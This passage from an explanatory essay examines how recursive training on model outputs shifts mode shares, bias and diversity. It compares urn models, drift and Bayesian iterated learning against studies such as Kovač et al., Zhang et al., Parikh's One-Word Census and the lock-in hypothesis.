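Some of the measured shift may be classification error. The classifier was trained on real news, but by the tenth generation of the unprotected loop, the text was largely incoherent. The first model's version of one left-leaning article about immigration was already a string of repeated phrases, and the classifier labelled it centre-leaning with over 99% confidence.

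Wang and colleagues also looked for neurons whose weights changed along with the bias or the quality of the text. They found 3,243 for bias and 1,033 for quality, with 389 in both groups. They took this limited overlap as a sign of separate causes. But two unrelated groups of those sizes, drawn from the 9,216 neurons tested, would share about 364 by chance. The overlap is what we would expect if the two kinds of change were unrelated, but it doesn't show that they occur in separate parts of the network.

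Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, found that bias grows less when a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data, which in urn terms means that f(x) stays close to x. Wang and colleagues tried a remedy based on this work. They trained the model for five times as long so that it overfitted, or partly memorised, its corpus. This reduced the bias in early generations but not in later ones, and the text deteriorated further.

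#### A direct test of the counting rule

In their rare-mode study, Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption that a model copies the proportions in its corpus. They trained each generation on 128 small pictures, some fresh and some from the previous model. T-shirts were the common mode, and bags made up 20%. They counted a chain as a failure if typical bags had fallen below half their original share after six rounds.

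They forecast the failure rate in two ways. The first assumed that every model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training set, as in the plain urn or pure drift, apart from the measured effect of any added noise. For the second, they trained many models for one round each on sets with known numbers of bags, recorded what each model produced, and chained these measured responses together mathematically.

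| Fresh real pictures out of 128 | Noise added to outputs | Chains that failed | Forecast if models copy proportions | Forecast from one-round tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2% | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| 72 | No | 8.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4% | 21.0% | 34.6% |
| 112 | Yes | 7.8% | 4.7% | 10.3% |

The copying assumption, f(x) = x, gave too low a failure rate in all four cases. But forecasts made by measuring the response in one-round tests and then iterating it were close. This supports the more general urn approach, in which the measured response replaces f(x) = x.

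The share of pictures labelled as bags held up, so T-shirts didn't take over in the usual sense. Typical bags fell to 57%, as described earlier, in the chains with 72 fresh pictures and added noise. Without noise, they still fell to 82%, although more than half of every training set was fresh. In each round, the noise moved a net 2% or so of the recycled pictures into the bag category and nearly 4% out of the group of typical bags. A two-colour urn wouldn't show this change, because its balls never become less typical examples of their colour.

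### Why outputs are not independent balls

Training a network also adds random variation. Two networks trained on the same corpus won't produce exactly the same share of bags, because training starts from random settings and presents examples in random order. The resulting error affects all of a network's outputs, so a bigger batch doesn't average it out. Zhang and colleagues show that ignoring this variation understates the chance that a rare mode disappears.

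Variation between training runs could speed up drift considerably. Suppose models are trained separately on the same million stories, and the share of happy stories they generate varies by about one percentage point from run to run. Sampling error alone would be only 0.05 points. Drift would then be as fast as if each generation contained about 2,500 stories, so a huge corpus might protect its common modes much less than the binomial calculation implies.

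Networks can also regenerate a lost mode. A plain urn with only red balls can never add a blue one, but after GPT-2 was fine-tuned on centre-leaning articles alone, 27% of the articles it wrote leaned left or right. Its earlier training data had included many kinds of political writing. A network may also combine what it has learned from different modes, so one trained on happy verse and unhappy prose could write unhappy verse. Fixation is therefore less final than in an urn, particularly if every generation starts again from a model trained on broad human data.

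Because modes share parameters, training on one can change the others. In majority-vote self-training, this let a single answer spread to problems where it had no initial lead. The spillover seems to be weaker between very different kinds of text. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a mixture of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, then had them generate each kind separately. They found 21 statistically significant links between properties of the human text and later losses of quality or diversity. Only three crossed from one kind of text to another. The web may therefore resemble several loosely linked urns, each of which could settle differently.

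The effect of retraining also varies with the data. In their main experiments, Kovač and colleagues ran chains of 20 generations. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh model of one to two billion parameters on 4,000 texts from a growing pool. On one collection of tweets, quality and diversity barely changed when a sixteenth of the new texts came from the model. Both declined more as this fraction rose to a half, but larger fractions added little to the decline.

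They then ran 1,600 chains on 800 groups of human texts. Where the effects were clear, groups with more varied wording lost more quality and diversity, while groups with more varied meanings or better writing lost less. They measured diversity and quality rather than mode shares, so the results don't show which kinds of text gained share. The results do suggest that no single feedback exponent will describe all corpora, even with the same model and sampling settings.

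Some texts may also count more than others in training. On Wikipedia, Kovač and colleagues found the largest losses at intermediate amounts of synthetic data rather than the highest. They suggest that a model learns more readily from text that fits its existing preferences, such as text by similar models. At intermediate amounts, it would then largely ignore the human text and learn from a small pool of synthetic text.

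They tested the idea with a toy model that drew whole numbers and had a built-in preference for even ones. The same pattern appeared only when the human data contained no even numbers. This supports the explanation but doesn't show that it applies to Wikipedia. If it does, human data would influence training less than their share of the corpus implies. For example, if each synthetic story influenced training twice as much as a human one, a corpus with 10% human stories would behave as though it had 5.3%, barely above the threshold for a temperature of 0.95.

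### Luck or built-in preference?

Suppose ten runs start with equal numbers of happy and unhappy endings, and the loop favours whichever is ahead. If the model has no bias toward either, the chance that all ten runs end with the same winner is 1 in 512. Ten identical winners would therefore be good evidence that the result was not due to luck alone.

A rival account comes from research on how languages evolve. In iterated learning, each person learns from the output of someone who learned in the same way. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed chains of such learners. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives every possible language a probability. The learner hears some sentences from the previous one, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces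 sentences in it for the next learner.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of finding a given language far along such a chain equals that language's prior probability, whichever language the chain began with. Giving each learner more sentences slows the convergence but doesn't change the final probabilities.

We can translate this into stories. Suppose a model's prior is worth 20 imaginary stories, of which 12 end happily, and each generation trains on 1,000 stories by its predecessor. The response function is

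f(x) = (1,000x + 12) / 1,020.

The curve meets the diagonal at 60%, with a slope of 0.98. Wherever a replacement loop starts, its average share of happy endings moves towards 60%, halving the distance every 35 generations. With a million stories per generation, halving the distance would take about 35,000 generations. Individual runs fluctuate around 60%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, but no run stays locked to its starting mode.

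Among other conditions, the theorem requires that all the learners share the same prior and that each learn only from the one before. Accumulation breaks the second of these conditions. If the developer kept every story, the 20 imaginary ones would count for less as the collection grew, and the share would move only about 2% of the way from its starting point to 60%, however long the loop ran.

The outcome also depends on how each learner chooses between possible habits. Suppose each learner thinks that the previous one writes either 70% or 30% happy endings, and gives the happier habit a prior probability of 60%. The learner then reads two stories and updates these probabilities. If it picks a habit at random according to the updated probabilities, learners adopt the happier habit 60% of the time in the long run. If it always picks the more probable habit, they adopt the happier one 85%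 of the time. Choosing the most likely option, as GPT-2 did in the political experiment, can therefore exaggerate a preference even when the preference itself hasn't changed.

*Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007) reports an experiment in which chains of people learned a numerical relationship from one another. As the theory predicts, the relationships converged on the learners' own biases. But the theorem behind this prediction assumes that learners follow Bayes' rule, which people and neural networks only approximate, so it can suggest what might happen in a training loop but can't prove that it will.

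#### Different starting points

The closest test with language models is another experiment by Kovač and colleagues. They retrained models on each of five collections of tweets by US senators, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tweets were left-wing. Another language model scored the tweets from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right).

The average lean became weaker in the most left-wing and most right-wing collections, grew stronger in a moderately left-wing one, and switched sides in a moderately right-wing one. All of these shifts were towards a position somewhat left of centre. A single attracting preference would produce this pattern, whereas an urn with two stable states would push left-leaning and right-leaning collections apart.

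The evidence has limits. The most extreme collections still kept part of their lean after 20 generations, so the starting data also affected the outcome. Neutral tweets mainly replaced extreme ones, which may partly reflect the sampling settings. A temperature of 1.5 made the probabilities of the more likely tokens more even, but a cut-off removed any token less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one. The model that scored the tweets may also be politically biased.

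Kovač and colleagues ran each experiment five times, but they report averages, which can hide whether different modes won in different runs. Zhang and colleagues ran hundreds of chains per setting. Some failed and others didn't, so chance affected what happened to the rare mode. But that mode, bags, started at only 20%, so the chains couldn't show which of two equally common modes would win.

#### A slight preference can hide luck

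Built-in preference and majority-favouring feedback can also act together. In a replacement loop at a temperature of 0.95 that starts with an even split and produces 1,000 stories per generation, the model would have to favour happy endings by about 2% for them to win 98% of runs. With a million stories per generation, a preference of 0.06% would be enough, because early sampling errors are much smaller.

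Repeated runs are therefore likely to produce different winners only if the loop is small or the model treats the competing modes almost identically. Ten large runs with the same winner would show that the model had a preference, but the loop might still be amplifying it. The lasting influence of the first choice that Hino and colleagues found among students would be very hard to see in such a loop.

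#### Chains without retraining

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) isolated a model's preferences by leaving out retraining. They had a model rephrase a sentence from a book summary, film script or news article, then repeatedly rephrase its own output, 50 times in all.

When the program always chose the most probable token, the chains soon reached one unchanging sentence or a short cycle of sentences. Such a program must eventually repeat itself if the number of possible sentences is finite, so how quickly it repeated is more informative than the repetition itself. The cycles differed between models. Starting from the same sentence about a prologue, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between two verbs meaning "begin", while Llama-3.1-8B settled on a pair of sentences with a new subject. Random sampling delayed repetition and produced many more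 distinct sentences.

This shows that a model's preferences can pull text towards particular forms even when nothing reinforces them. The starting sentence also mattered, and longer ones generally led to more variety. But the model was asked to preserve meaning when rephrasing, which partly explains why the starting sentence had a lasting influence. Geng and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether retraining would strengthen the preferences they observed.

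#### Models that give the same answers

If the winning modes were random and independent for each developer, we would expect different models to favour different answers. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put 96 one-word questions to 105 language models, up to eight times each, and found that they often favoured the same answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to "Name a tree", and "hammer" made up 95% of the tools named. When the models were asked to pick any word, the answer was "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total.

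The winning answer was the candidate most common in written English in only 14 of the 96 categories, so the models did not simply repeat common words. If they had picked among the candidates in proportion to word frequency, the winner would have averaged 12% of the answers, but it averaged 63%. This doesn't rule out copying from the training data, because how often "oak" appears overall is not the same as how often it appears as an example of a tree.

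People share some of these preferences but less strongly. In an older survey of American students, 31% named oak as their first tree. Across 20 categories that Parikh could compare, the top answer averaged 69% among models and 36% among people. The two surveys used different procedures, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Parikh also examined open models at several stages of training. Before any fine-tuning, they ranked the field's favourite first among about six candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning on example answers then made the favourites much more common. In the largest model, the favourites' share rose from 23% to 54%, and later stages changed it little.

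This looks more like shared preference than independent luck, but the models are not independent runs. Developers train them on overlapping web text and sometimes on one another's outputs, so one early accident could have spread through the shared data. The models' agreement would then reflect a single urn's outcome. Further training of a base model can also change its favourite answers. Two versions of DeepSeek's model built from the same base had different favourites in 40 of the 96 categories.

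### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A better test would use two kinds of output that a program can label reliably and that stay recognisable over many generations. The experimenters would run a replacement loop many times from each of several starting shares. Every run would use the same training method but different random choices. The accounts then predict different results:

| Account | Repeated runs from 50% | Runs from 20% and 80% |
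|---|---|---|
| Drift alone | Each mode eventually wins about half | Each mode wins in proportion to its starting share |
| Feedback that favours the majority, with no built-in preference | Each mode leads in about half | The mode that starts ahead usually leads |
| The same feedback with a built-in preference | The preferred mode usually leads | The other mode can lead only if it starts beyond the tipping point |
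| Iterated learning with a preference for a particular mixture | All runs fluctuate around the same share | All runs approach that same share |

Repeating the experiment with base models trained on separate collections of human text would help distinguish the effects of the network from those of shared data. Adding an accumulation loop would show whether keeping old data only slows the changes or also alters the winner.

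The experimenters should also measure the response function directly, as Zhang and colleagues did with their one-round tests, because lock-in may take too long to appear. Weak biases would be far harder to detect than strong ones. At a temperature of 0.95, for example, a model trained on a corpus with 55% happy endings should produce 55.26%. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take about 150,000 stories. If separately trained models also varied by one percentage point, it would take about 60 models.

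One-round measurements predict later rounds only if the response stays the same from round to round. In tests on simple two-dimensional data, they accurately predicted the results of six rounds for nine of ten types of generative model, with average errors of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a standard DDIM diffusion sampler, the average error was 16.4 points, because each generation scattered more of its outputs away from the real data. Stopping the sampling process early largely fixed this.

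Even the full experiment might not distinguish drift from a prior that favors nearly all stories ending the same way but doesn't favor any particular ending. With such a prior, different runs would settle on different endings, as in an urn, although in theory each run would switch between endings over a very long time. If the prior carried only as much weight as a tenth of a story, the influence of the starting share would take about 7,000 generations to halve in a loop with 1,000 stories per generation. The loop would therefore look just like drift over any realistic number of generations.

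### Loops that run through people

People can also carry a model's output into the next round of training by adopting its opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of users who each make noisy measurements of an unknown quantity. They tell their estimates to an AI system, which combines them and reports the result to the users. The users treat this report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own estimates.

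In their model, the AI system gives the users' stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and the users give the AI system's confidence a weight of λ₂. With N − 1 users, one trip through the AI system and back multiplies shared confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is below 1, old evidence fades with each trip and new measurements eventually lead everybody to the truth. If it is above 1, old evidence grows exponentially while new evidence grows only steadily, so the group becomes certain of a wrong value that depends heavily on errors in the first few measurements. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to push the number above 1.

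This loop resembles the urn in that early luck has a permanent effect once feedback passes a critical strength. But no opinion has to begin with a majority, and the loop increases confidence in an estimate rather than the share of one mode. Qiu and colleagues assume that users never notice that the AI system is repeating their own evidence. The critical strength might be much higher if people checked facts or trusted the system less as the number of users grew.

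They then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, and used the same model as an adviser that could see everyone's opinion. On all four political and social questions, the group moved close to one end of the range of opinions. In one case, views that had started in two camps were almost identical after 200 rounds. The convergence is consistent with a feedback loop, but the simulation didn't retrain the model, and it doesn't show whether the group ended up on that side by chance or because of the model's own opinion.

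Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. The trend in diversity turned downwards at each of three switches to a newer model. Over the whole period, however, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5.

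A follow-up analysis of the most active users, which allowed for differences between individuals, linked the switches to lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the trends changed. They measured the variety of ideas, not the share of each one, so the data can't show whether the most common opinions gained ground.
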